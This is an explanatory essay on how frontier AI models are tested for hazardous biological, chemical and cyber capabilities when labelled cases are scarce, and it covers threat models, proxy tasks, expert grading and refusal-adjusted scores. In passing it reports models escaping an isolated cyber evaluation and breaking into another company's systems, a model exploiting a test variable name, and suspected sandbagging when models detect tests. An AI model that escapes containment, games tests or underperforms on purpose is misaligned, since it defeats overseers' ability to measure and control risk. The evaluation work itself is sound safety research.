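# Evaluating AI models on novel hazardous-capability tasks with few labelled examples

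## What is being estimated, and why labelled cases are scarce

A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could materially help someone, or the model itself, cause severe harm. Most such tests concern biological and chemical weapons or attacks on computer networks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer delays release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer assumes it probably lacks the dangerous ability, though that assumption can rest on very few test problems.

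Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. Governments also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has run more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five developers, who also hand over versions with weaker safety guardrails, as The Decoder reports in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also bring in outside testers, such as Irregular for cyberattacks and SecureBio for biology. For the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological questions. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access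 To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often have limited access, information and time.

Decisions about release, access and security depend on the results. OpenAI sorts its models into risk levels. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. "Critical" means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole engineering cycle without a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry, and describes the encryption, isolation and monitoring used to protect it. OpenAI also limits access to a biology model to trusted organisations, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Assessments of the same model can differ. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary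 on a later release, thezvi reads OpenAI's own biological tests as showing very little progress, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements.

### Ability, success rate and added harm

"Can the model do something dangerous?" runs together three quantities that need different evidence.

One question is whether the model can do the task at all. A single verified success shows that it can, but no number of failures shows that it can't, because a better prompt, better tools or further training might have turned a failure into a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat a demonstrated ability as a lower bound, and OpenAI interprets its results for Astra the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that performance depends heavily on the examples and prompt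 used, which makes it hard to show with confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

How often a model succeeds is a separate question from whether it can succeed at all. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined cyber challenges "at least once". For another of its test suites, where the model must carry an attack through from planning to recovery from its own mistakes, Irregular instead gives an average success rate of 59 percent. Under the first measure, a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts would get the same credit as one that succeeds every time. The difference may matter little to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but a great deal to someone with the materials for only one attempt.

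Evaluators also need to estimate the harm that the model's use would add, which depends on who is using it and what that person could already do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the user's existing money, skill and equipment to a partly built ladder, to which a model may add a few rungs. The same help can bring a well-equipped laboratory within reach of a harmful outcome and leave a novice far from it. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they already had. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 people did hands-on laboratory work, where mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed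 a multi-stage task. The two results are compatible, since writing a plan and carrying it out are different tasks. The trial also provides little evidence about models released a year later.

### Cases, runs, labels and two kinds of error

A case is one distinct test problem. Repeated runs on the same problem do not count as new cases, because they show how reliably the model solves that problem but very little about how it would do on others. A case is labelled when an expert or an experiment has provided a trustworthy verdict on the model's answer. A computer program can often grade answers at very little cost, but its grades do not count as labels until someone has checked how well they agree with experts' verdicts. The target task is the dangerous task that the evaluation is about. A proxy task is a safer or cheaper task that evaluators run instead, using the result as evidence about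 the target.

A score can differ from the true value because of sampling error or bias. Sampling error comes from chance in which problems were chosen. Another dozen problems of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and this error matters less as evaluators add cases. Bias shifts the score in the same direction no matter how many cases they add.

OpenAI's results for Astra include an example of bias. The model scored 63 percent on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological know-how, but it had declined to answer many of them because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some hazardous requests. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90 percent. OpenAI uses the expert baseline of 80 percent as its warning line, so whether the model crosses that line depends on how one counts refusals. Adding a thousand similar questions would not fix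 this. Bias can also inflate a score. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some interim versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test environment to infer that each problem had exactly one right answer.

### Why trustworthy verdicts are few

Testers cannot lawfully release a pathogen or break into a working power station to find out whether a model's plan would work, so they use substitutes. OpenAI chose a "benign experimental system" when it had GPT-5 improve a laboratory method in 2025, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). For cyberattacks, AISI has experts build simulated networks, which so far lack the active defenders and the penalties for triggering alarms that a well-guarded real network would have. Even a substitute can be dangerous to run. In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation got out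 of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS argues that, after such containment failures, safe tests should not try to reproduce real settings perfectly. That is sensible, but results from a safer version of a task provide less information about the real one.

Few people can judge the answers. OpenAI's human baseline for one set of laboratory troubleshooting questions came from 12 scientists with doctorates, and it surveyed 14 outside experts to help set warning lines for three new biology tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this shortage is structural. A good evaluator needs deep knowledge of the field, judgement that is hard to write down as rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and some skill in designing tests, and few people have all four. Mathematics has a milder form of the same problem. *Benchmarking at the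 Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that research mathematicians reportedly needed months to write the few hundred problems in the well-known FrontierMath test. Small counts are therefore normal. OpenAI's Bio-Probe evaluation has 21 results, and METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, is short of very long tasks.

Evaluators in biology also have to wait for results. OpenAI's account of its laboratory work notes that a mathematical argument can be checked at a desk, whereas most advances in biology need experiments, usually several rounds of them. In one of the new tests for Astra, the model must predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve alongside its host, and the experiment behind the test ran for 30 days. That is as long as the government may have to test a new model before release. A presidential order of June 2026 asks American developers to give it access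 to their most advanced models up to 30 days ahead, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI avoided the delay by using measurements that scientists had already made but not published. This works well, but it limits the test to experiments that somebody has already done.

Other labelled cases exist but are kept secret. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and CBS News found that the White House was keeping its testing framework confidential, so outsiders could not tell what standard the models had to meet. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It described this external review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. Apart from any weapons risk, developers keep questions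 secret because a later model may train on published ones, which would make its right answers weak evidence of ability. OpenAI has never published its 60 questions on hands-on know-how. These precautions are reasonable, but together they leave evaluators with small, separate collections that they cannot easily combine.

A novel threat has no past cases. Several people working on biological risk who spoke to The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026) cited a precedent from 1995, when the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on Tokyo trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, but that attack used a known chemical agent. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the world had not yet seen the creation of completely unknown biological threats (Fortune, 2025). For known software weaknesses, evaluators can train a model on examples and test how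 capable it becomes. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this does not work for undiscovered kinds of attack, because there are no examples to train on. Evaluators also have no correct answers to grade the model against.

### Why a large set of easier questions does not fill the gap

Evaluators do have large question sets on roughly the right subject. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, on which 36 experts averaged 22 percent and Astra scored 56 percent. With that many questions, sampling error is modest, but they may not substitute for the dozen labelled cases that evaluators cannot get.

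According to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, ten thousand less expert question-writers cannot replace a hundred very good ones, because they produce a mass of easy and medium questions that frontier models answer well whether or not they could do anything harder. OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests for the High level in biology are now too easy in this way, and may retire them. Irregular's results on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware show that scores on easy challenges can be a poor guide to scores on harder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, succeeded on 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones, while Astra succeeded on 63 percent and 39 percent. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, which Irregular calls Elite.

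A deeper difficulty is that the test questions differ from the real tasks of interest. Barnett and Thiergart observe that if a model gets 60 percent on a sample from a standard set of cybersecurity questions, one can expect about the same on the rest of that set. Real attacks are not drawn from the set, so adding questions makes the estimate for the set more precise but doesn't bring it any closer to the target task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that benchmark scores mix the ability in question with accidents of the test environment, which can push the score up or down. The paper recommends more realistic exercises, in which people read through what the model did and may help it past irrelevant obstacles, but these rely on small samples, so cases are scarce again.

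Easier questions are still useful because success on related tasks is evidence about a new one, provided evaluators can say how closely the tasks are related.

### The twelve-case example

In an invented example, experts have labelled 12 cases of a new task, a proxy for one too dangerous to run. The model solves 3. The experts then set a harder version of the same 12 problems, in which the model must complete the whole task without being given the steps, and it solves none. The evaluators also have labelled results from five related tasks, and more cases of the new task that only a computer program has graded.

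| Evidence | Cases | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 12 | Expert label | 3 solved |
| New task, end-to-end version | The same 12 | Expert label | 0 solved |
| Related task A | 80 | Label | 60 percent solved |
| Related task B | 80 | Label | 52 percent solved |
| Related task C | 80 | Label | 45 percent solved |
| Related task D | 80 | Label | 38 percent solved |
| Related task E | 80 | Label | 30 percent solved |
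| New task, further cases | 300 | Automatic grade only | Accuracy of the grades unknown |

The evaluators would worry if the model's true success rate on the new task were 50 percent. The true success rate is the share of problems the model would solve if they could test it on every problem of that kind and get a trustworthy verdict each time. The end-to-end version reuses the same 12 problems, so it does not give them 24 cases. The 3 solved cases show that the model can sometimes do the new task, but not how close its true rate is to 50 percent. Nothing in the table measures how much a person would gain from the model's help.

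## Turning a feared capability into tasks that can be tested safely

The 12 labelled cases in the invented example are useful only if the evaluators chose the right task. A worry such as "AI could help someone build a biological weapon" is too vague to specify a task or be contradicted by a test result. Evaluators therefore begin with a threat model, which sets out who would cause the harm, what they already have and which steps they would take. From it they derive a claim that a test could refute. The claim has to name a task, the conditions under which the AI model attempts it, and how often the model would have to succeed.

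OpenAI's definition of the Critical level for cyberattacks comes close to such a claim. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, summarises the definition as a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a range of well-defended systems without human direction. Each condition excludes some tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but that score cannot show whether it can discover and exploit unknown ones. Two other results are more relevant. The model found and used two previously unknown flaws during testing, and in expert-led tests it built a working attack on a hardened browser from flaws it had discovered itself.

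A precise threat model also makes clear what a test leaves out. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models, assumes an attacker with a general scientific education, no expertise in the field and no laboratory, who can question a commercial model as often as they like. This attacker has to acquire hazardous knowledge, get past the model's refusals, and obtain instructions specific enough to act on. Because the threat model includes no laboratory work, the results cannot show whether a person could carry out the instructions.

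For the twelve-case example, suppose the attacker is a trained technician with a small laboratory who can manage every step of a harmful project except one. The new task is a harmless version of that step. The evaluators claim that the model, with the tools such a technician would have, can solve at least half of all problems of this kind.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Evaluators who want to show that a model has a dangerous capability look for success on a task at least as hard as the dangerous one. The task should be realistic and exclude any help that an attacker would lack, and then a single verified success may be enough. To rule the capability out, evaluators look for failure on an easier task that any attacker would have to complete. They should give the model every advantage, including hints, good tools and a simplified problem, because a model that still fails is unlikely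 to manage the dangerous one.

The invented example includes both kinds of test. The model solved 3 of the 12 ordinary problems, for which the experts supply the steps. If it had solved none, the evaluators would have had some reason to think the danger remote. Its 12 failures on the end-to-end version are weak evidence of safety because that test was hard, though a success would have been alarming. The evaluators can therefore neither confirm the danger nor rule it out, which is common for models of middling ability.

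AISI's hardest network test was clearly an attempt to rule in a capability. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solved it in all 12 attempts. Because every attempt was on the same network, the results are little evidence about other networks.

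AISI described the result as showing the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. That is right for the simulated network, but a real attack is harder in some respects. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. An outside attacker would first have to get in, then avoid or outpace any security team that was watching. So the result shows that the models can take over this kind of network from the inside. AISI plans to separately test attacks that start from outside.

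A model's failure on a step rules out the feared capability only if two further conditions hold. The attacker must have no way round that step, such as buying a product or hiring someone. The failure must also reflect the model's real limits, which is hard to establish when a model may underperform because it detects a test. thezvi suspects that this happened in some of the biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

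### Finding the step that limits the attacker

A model adds little danger by helping with steps of a harmful project that the attacker can already do. To find the step where the model's help would matter most, evaluators can go through the threat model and estimate how often the attacker it describes would fail at each step with the internet, existing software and paid help. They can set aside any step that the attacker could buy or bypass, then test the remaining step that would stop the attacker most often.

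Which step is the main barrier depends on the attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person working in biology. If so, written questions can reveal little about the danger from novices. But the essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* disputes the focus on novices. It points out that Aum Shinrikyo and the people behind the 2001 anthrax attacks were not novices, and argues that the greater worry is a trained person who lacks one piece of knowledge, equipment or procedure. For such a person, a written answer could be the missing piece. Evaluators cannot tell whether a high score on a written test is alarming until they decide which of these two attackers they are assessing.

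Success on an easy step is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose 95 percent of harmless models and 99 percent of dangerous ones would pass an easy test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 99/95, or about 1.04. If 10 percent of harmless models and 60 percent of dangerous ones would pass a test of the limiting step, a pass on that test multiplies the odds by six. The easy test is still useful when a weak model fails it. Failure divides the odds by five, because 1 percent of dangerous models would fail, against 5 percent of harmless ones. Once every new model passes, the easy test no longer helps evaluators decide anything.

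### What each kind of proxy keeps and loses

Evaluators can rarely run the limiting step itself, so they choose a proxy task that keeps the part they most need to know about.

| Kind of proxy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Facts and judgement about hazardous work, over many cases | Doing the work and recovering from mistakes |
| Benign analogue | Practical skill and realistic delays | Difficulties peculiar to the dangerous material |
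| Component of a workflow | A real step with a checkable result | Choosing the steps and joining them up |
| Simulation | A long series of dependent decisions | Anything the designers left out |
| Open-ended research | Invention of new methods | A direct link to harm |

**Knowledge questions** take the fewest resources to test, but many are now too easy for models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models quickly approach perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. SecureBio's virology test, which asks a model to work out what went wrong in a laboratory scenario, has stayed difficult for longer. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), but it remained unclear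 whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* gives one reason for caution, which is that the virology test covers only a single exchange. Someone whose experiment fails for a week needs help that responds to each new result.

SecureBio has since written a version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, such as picking up clues from the wording. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts do not explain much of its score. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on these tests and on one about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. A new model can therefore look more capable than the last on one test and less capable on a test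 of a neighbouring subject.

**A benign analogue** keeps the practical work and replaces the dangerous material with something harmless. In the Los Alamos pilot, employees with no laboratory experience had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce a marker molecule, and have an instrument confirm the result. This involves handling materials, waiting and failed attempts, which a written question cannot reproduce. Such studies can take months to plan and run. The evaluators also have to argue that the harmless procedure is about as difficult as the dangerous one, because they cannot run the dangerous one to check.

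**Components of a workflow** are steps that evaluators take from a longer process and test separately. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces ABC-Bench, a set of three such tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. The agent must design DNA fragments that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join, redesign an order to evade suppliers' safety screening, and write code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. SecureBio chose these steps because they are technically difficult and a computer can score them objectively.

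Every model SecureBio tested did better than the median human expert on all three tasks. The experts were biologists with doctorates, at least a year of molecular biology experience and two years of programming experience. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the fragments perfectly in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the robot code perfectly in every run. The models did worse at avoiding the screening, for which there is little published guidance. SecureBio concludes that the models are strong on well-documented methods and weaker when a problem needs a new idea.

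The models' lead over the expert biologists is less alarming than it sounds because part of it reflects programming skill. All three tasks required Python programming, where the biologists fell furthest behind. That part of the lead matters only if a lack of programming skill would stop the attacker in the threat model. SecureBio suggests that the screening task, where the biologists were most competitive, may be the most relevant to biosecurity. It is also the only one of the three tasks that still distinguishes between the best models. On a later version of the task, GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards scored 69.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8 percent.

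SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. An assistant gave the OpenAI model o4-mini-high the kit's instructions, the positions of the materials and live photographs, and passed error messages back until the code ran. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly. This is good evidence that the code can work in a laboratory, but only for one experiment that a person set up. Success on separate components also does not show that a model would choose the right steps, or notice when an early mistake had spoiled a later step. In April 2026, SecureBio tested another pre-release model, which exceeded all the expert scores on the knowledge tests, but SecureBio called the model's strong results on tasks for agents "less conclusive".

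**Simulations** test the steps together. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes one by Sequitur Research. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and design a two-stage assessment to check its first findings, which would take several weeks in reality. It had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without guidance once a run had started.

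This covers far more of the path than ABC-Bench does, but the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so the results apply more to a capable organisation than to a person with improvised equipment. A simulated sample also goes wrong only in ways the designers thought to include. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for what would count as concerning help. Sequitur's finding of large improvements shows the direction of change, but no score could have refuted a claim about danger, because nobody had decided beforehand which score would indicate danger. If the threshold were chosen after seeing the results, it would be easy to pick one that the model happens to fall below.

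**Open-ended research tasks** are meant for threats that nobody can describe in advance. In EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory OpenAI evaluation that Turner also quotes, the model must invent and implement new methods for predicting biological results, such as enzyme function, protein stability, or which bacteria a virus will infect. OpenAI scores the accuracy of the predictions on held-out data and grades the novelty of the method separately. This is sensible because a method can be very accurate without being original, or original but useless. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

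However, a clever prediction method is still many steps away from a new threat. A model might also be creative with data and code but poor at thinking of new biological mechanisms. Novelty is also hard to grade. Anthropic observes in *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* that biology has many right ways to do the same thing, so evaluators cannot simply compare a method with a reference answer.

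OpenAI came closer to the feared task by asking two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw sensitive ideas about new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The experts judged the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats. But OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might when looking for ideas. OpenAI's Critical level for biology concerns help to experts, who would ask better questions and recognise a promising answer. The exercise is therefore useful evidence about the risk from non-expert attackers, but much weaker evidence that the model is below the Critical level.

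### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

A model may have dangerous knowledge and refuse to share it, so evaluators often want to combine what it knows with how readily it answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, note that the direct approach would be to put realistic dangerous requests to the model and compare its replies with experts' answers. They know of no such dataset, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" from two easier measurements:

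*accuracy on a proxy × rate of compliance with dangerous requests*

The toolkit measures accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 mostly benign multiple-choice questions. Where a model would have refused to answer, the toolkit takes whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability. It measures the compliance rate on separate, openly harmful requests that another AI model wrote: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. A language model then judges whether each reply complied. The method is practical because no expert has to write or grade a dangerous answer.

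Dombrowski and colleagues calculate the product with a model's safeguards in place and again after removing them, and call the difference the safety gap. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap was wider for larger models, as one would expect if they have more knowledge but their safeguards keep them from sharing it.

Evaluators want to know the share of dangerous requests that the model answers correctly. This equals the compliance rate multiplied by the model's accuracy on the dangerous requests it answers. The toolkit uses accuracy on the proxy in place of that accuracy, so its estimate is right only if the two are equal.

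Suppose a model scores 70 percent on the proxy and complies with 40 percent of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that it answers 28 percent of dangerous requests correctly. If the requests it complies with are mostly vague ones that any textbook covers, it might get 90 percent of them right, and the true figure would be 36 percent. If they need a working plan, which is much harder than choosing among four options, it might get 20 percent right, and the true figure would be 8 percent. Guessing can also inflate the estimate, because a model with no relevant knowledge would score about 25 percent on four-option questions. If that model complied with every request, its estimated capability would be about 25 percent.

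Refusals can make the estimate unreliable even when the proxy is exactly as hard as the dangerous requests. If a model could answer 70 percent of those requests correctly but complies with only 40 percent, the share it actually answers correctly could be anywhere from 10 to 40 percent. It is 28 percent only if refusals are unrelated to whether the model could answer correctly. This problem doesn't arise when a model complies with every request, so the toolkit's figures are more trustworthy for models without safeguards. For both kinds of model, it remains uncertain whether multiple-choice accuracy carries over to real requests.

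A grader could reasonably count some replies as either compliance or refusal. When SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra to help avoid DNA screening, the model refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, but in some cases it replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warns that the method the model supplied might still work on the hazardous sequence.

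Jin and colleagues argue against reducing a model's risk to a single number. FUSE reports a model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated pressure, how often it declines harmful requests, and how usable its answers are when it complies (severity). In their view, knowledge alone overstates the risk if the model refuses to share it, while a high refusal rate understates the risk if the few answers that get through are detailed. They also point out that the measurements have different units, so adding them up would be meaningless. Knowledge is an ability estimate from item response theory, which infers each model's ability and each question's difficulty together; resistance and severity are scores from a grading scheme; and the refusal rate is a proportion.

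The Safety Gap product multiplies two proportions, so the point about units does not apply to it, and its meaning is clear if its assumption holds. FUSE's results are a more serious problem for it. Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological questions. Knowledge, resistance and the severity of harmful answers were only weakly to moderately related, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.56. Knowledge rose over time within every model family, while severity stayed within an 8.6-point band on a 100-point scale. If that pattern is general, a product based on knowledge would show fully compliant models becoming more dangerous even though their harmful answers had become no more usable.

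Twelve models are too few to estimate those correlations precisely. The AI judge that assigned the severity scores ranked the answers in roughly the same order as three human experts did, but scored them 18.4 points higher on average, so Jin and colleagues use its scores to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. Their results give good reason to doubt that proxy accuracy can stand in for the quality of harmful answers, but they do not show how much error this substitution introduces.

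Reporting accuracy and compliance separately also helps readers judge how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. A model with 70 percent accuracy and 40 percent compliance has the same product as one with 40 percent accuracy and 70 percent compliance. But the first becomes much more dangerous if someone removes its safeguards, while the second has less knowledge to release. Dombrowski and colleagues partly deal with this by measuring each model before and after removing its safeguards, but a reader who sees only one product cannot tell the two models apart.

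Evaluators who need a single estimate can measure how often the model's answers to dangerous requests are correct. They would draw a random sample of those answers and have experts grade them in a secure setting. If the experts found 5 of 20 answers correct, the estimate for a model that complies 40 percent of the time would be 10 percent, rather than the 28 percent based on the proxy. An estimate from only 20 answers would be imprecise, but it would depend on the accuracy of the experts' grading rather than on the proxy.

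## Getting reliable labels from a few experts

An estimate based on experts' grades is only as accurate as those grades, and experts make mistakes. When a score is based on 12 cases, one wrong grade shifts it by more than eight percentage points. Evaluators therefore need to know what errors to expect in each kind of verdict, and how far cheap automatic grades can make up for a shortage of experts.

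### Where a verdict comes from

An experiment comes closest to giving a definitive label. To test whether GPT-6.2 could design proteins that attach to medically important targets, OpenAI's partner Onava made the proteins and measured whether they attached. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of 322 designs did, or 10.9 percent. Even this figure depends on human choices. OpenAI acknowledges that an older specialised model had higher reported success rates, but points out that rates vary with how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing them and how they define attachment. Specialised models also helped supply the proteins' sequences and choose which candidates to test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, so the result measures the whole process rather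 than GPT-6.2 alone.

Experts are quicker, and they can judge a plan that nobody could safely try out. But they may accept a wrong answer because it is fluent, or mark down a correct method because it is unfamiliar. The second problem gets worse as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 percent on SecureBio's test of niche biology that only a handful of specialists in the world know, and it beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. When a model like that contradicts an expert working slightly outside their specialty, the expert may well be wrong.

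Experts grade more consistently when they use a written rubric that lists what a good answer must contain and how many marks each point earns. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a set of biology tasks on which a model passes if it earns at least 70 percent of the marks. Under such a rule, an answer could pass while omitting the one step on which the work depends, unless the rubric makes that step compulsory. Of the expert reviewers, 96.6 percent agreed that the tasks were strong, which supports the quality of the questions but does not show that two people using the rubric would give the same answer the same mark.

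Automatic graders either apply fixed rules or use another AI model as a judge. *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) uses fixed rules to grade AI agents' analyses of biological data. A number must fall within a set tolerance, a list must overlap sufficiently with the reference list, and an answer in several parts passes only if every part does. Such a grader isn't affected by fatigue, but it repeats any mistake in its rules. If the tolerance is too tight, it fails every correct answer that falls just outside. An answer in the wrong format also fails, even if the science is good. AI judges can grade free text, but they have their own biases. The judge in the FUSE study, for example, was too severe.

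### What a few wrong labels do

In the twelve-case example, experts passed 3 answers, or 25 percent. If they wrongly passed one answer, the correct score is 17 percent, and if they wrongly failed one, it is 33 percent. On related task A, which has 80 cases, one wrong label would change the score by only 1.25 points.

Wrong labels also tend to inflate a low score. Suppose experts misjudge one answer in ten, whether the answer is right or wrong. For a model that solves half the problems, the false passes and false failures balance out, and the expected score is still 50 percent. For a model that solves none, every mistake is a false pass. Its expected score is 10 percent, and the experts have a 72 percent chance of passing at least one of its 12 answers. This matters a great deal when evaluators treat a single verified success as proof that the model has an ability, so they should have a second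 expert check every pass before they announce it. But rechecking only the passes removes false passes and leaves false failures, which biases the score downwards. With only 12 answers, they can recheck them all.

Some cases have no label because the model refuses to answer. Wang and colleagues leave refusals out of their main score, which is reasonable because a model can only demonstrate an ability on questions it attempts. But this means that different models are scored on different questions. On problems about how readily a pathogen spreads, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 percent with one set of supporting software and 58 percent with another. The scores differed because it refused tasks with the first set that it attempted and failed with the second.

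### Disagreement and blind grading

The simplest way to find out how reliable experts are is to have two of them grade every answer separately. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading, though, when most answers fail. Suppose each expert passes 3 of the 12 answers, but they have only 2 of those passes in common. They agree on 10 cases out of 12, or 83 percent, which sounds good. Two people who each passed a quarter of the answers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the experts achieved:

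*(0.833 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.56*

The experts achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Because they disagreed on two answers, the model's score could be from 2 to 4 out of 12. A third expert could break the ties, but evaluators should still report the range, since a 2–1 vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous one.

Sometimes experts disagree because the question has no clear answer. In one BioSecBench-Function problem, AI agents must decide whether to reject a possible antibody treatment on the grounds that a new virus variant escapes it. The measurements conflict, and the right answer is to wait for another experiment, which later supported the treatment. Nearly every agent rejected it. Claude Opus 5 did so in all eight graded attempts, often after naming the missing experiment. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weakest models overall, consistently chose to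 wait. Experts who could only answer yes or no could not have given the right answer, so grading forms should include an option for inconclusive evidence.

Blind grading protects labels from bias due to experts' expectations. The experts should not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, or what grade the other expert or an automatic grader gave it. Evaluators can check whether an expert is unusually strict or lenient by mixing in answers by human specialists and a few answers they already know to be right or wrong. They should also decide what counts as a pass before anyone reads the answers.

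None of this works well when experts question the model themselves, as the two pandemic scientists did with GPT-6.2 Astra. They knew what they were testing, and the passage of OpenAI's system card that Turner quotes gives only their joint verdict. Separate verdicts, written before they conferred, would have shown whether each had reached that view independently. Comparing the different outside assessments of the model can't measure the experts' reliability either, because each group set its own tasks.

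### Unpublished results or published data

A correct label is of little use if the model's training data included the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. Bio-Probe and BioSecBench-Function both take their correct answers from real experiments, but one puts avoiding contamination ahead of having enough cases, and the other does the opposite.

For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. They had not yet shared the results publicly, so the model was very unlikely to have memorised them. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, tests a similar skill, which is valuable because it lets researchers choose promising experiments before paying for them.

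The drawback is that the test is very small. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 21 hypotheses would get at least 14 right about 9 percent of the time. The results also come in groups, three per academic on average, and experiments from one laboratory may share methods and ideas. If so, the 21 results contain less information than 21 from separate laboratories would. The academics may also have chosen their clearest results, which could be easier to predict than most. Once they publish the results, later models may be trained on the answers.

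Wang and colleagues had eight experts build 111 problems from published datasets. In each problem, an AI agent must use experimental data to work out a property of a virus, bacterium or toxin, such as whether it resists a drug. The best of 22 combinations of model and supporting software got 50.3 percent right, and the average was 37.6 percent. Each combination attempted every problem three times, but Wang and colleagues base their margins of error on the number of problems, not the number of runs.

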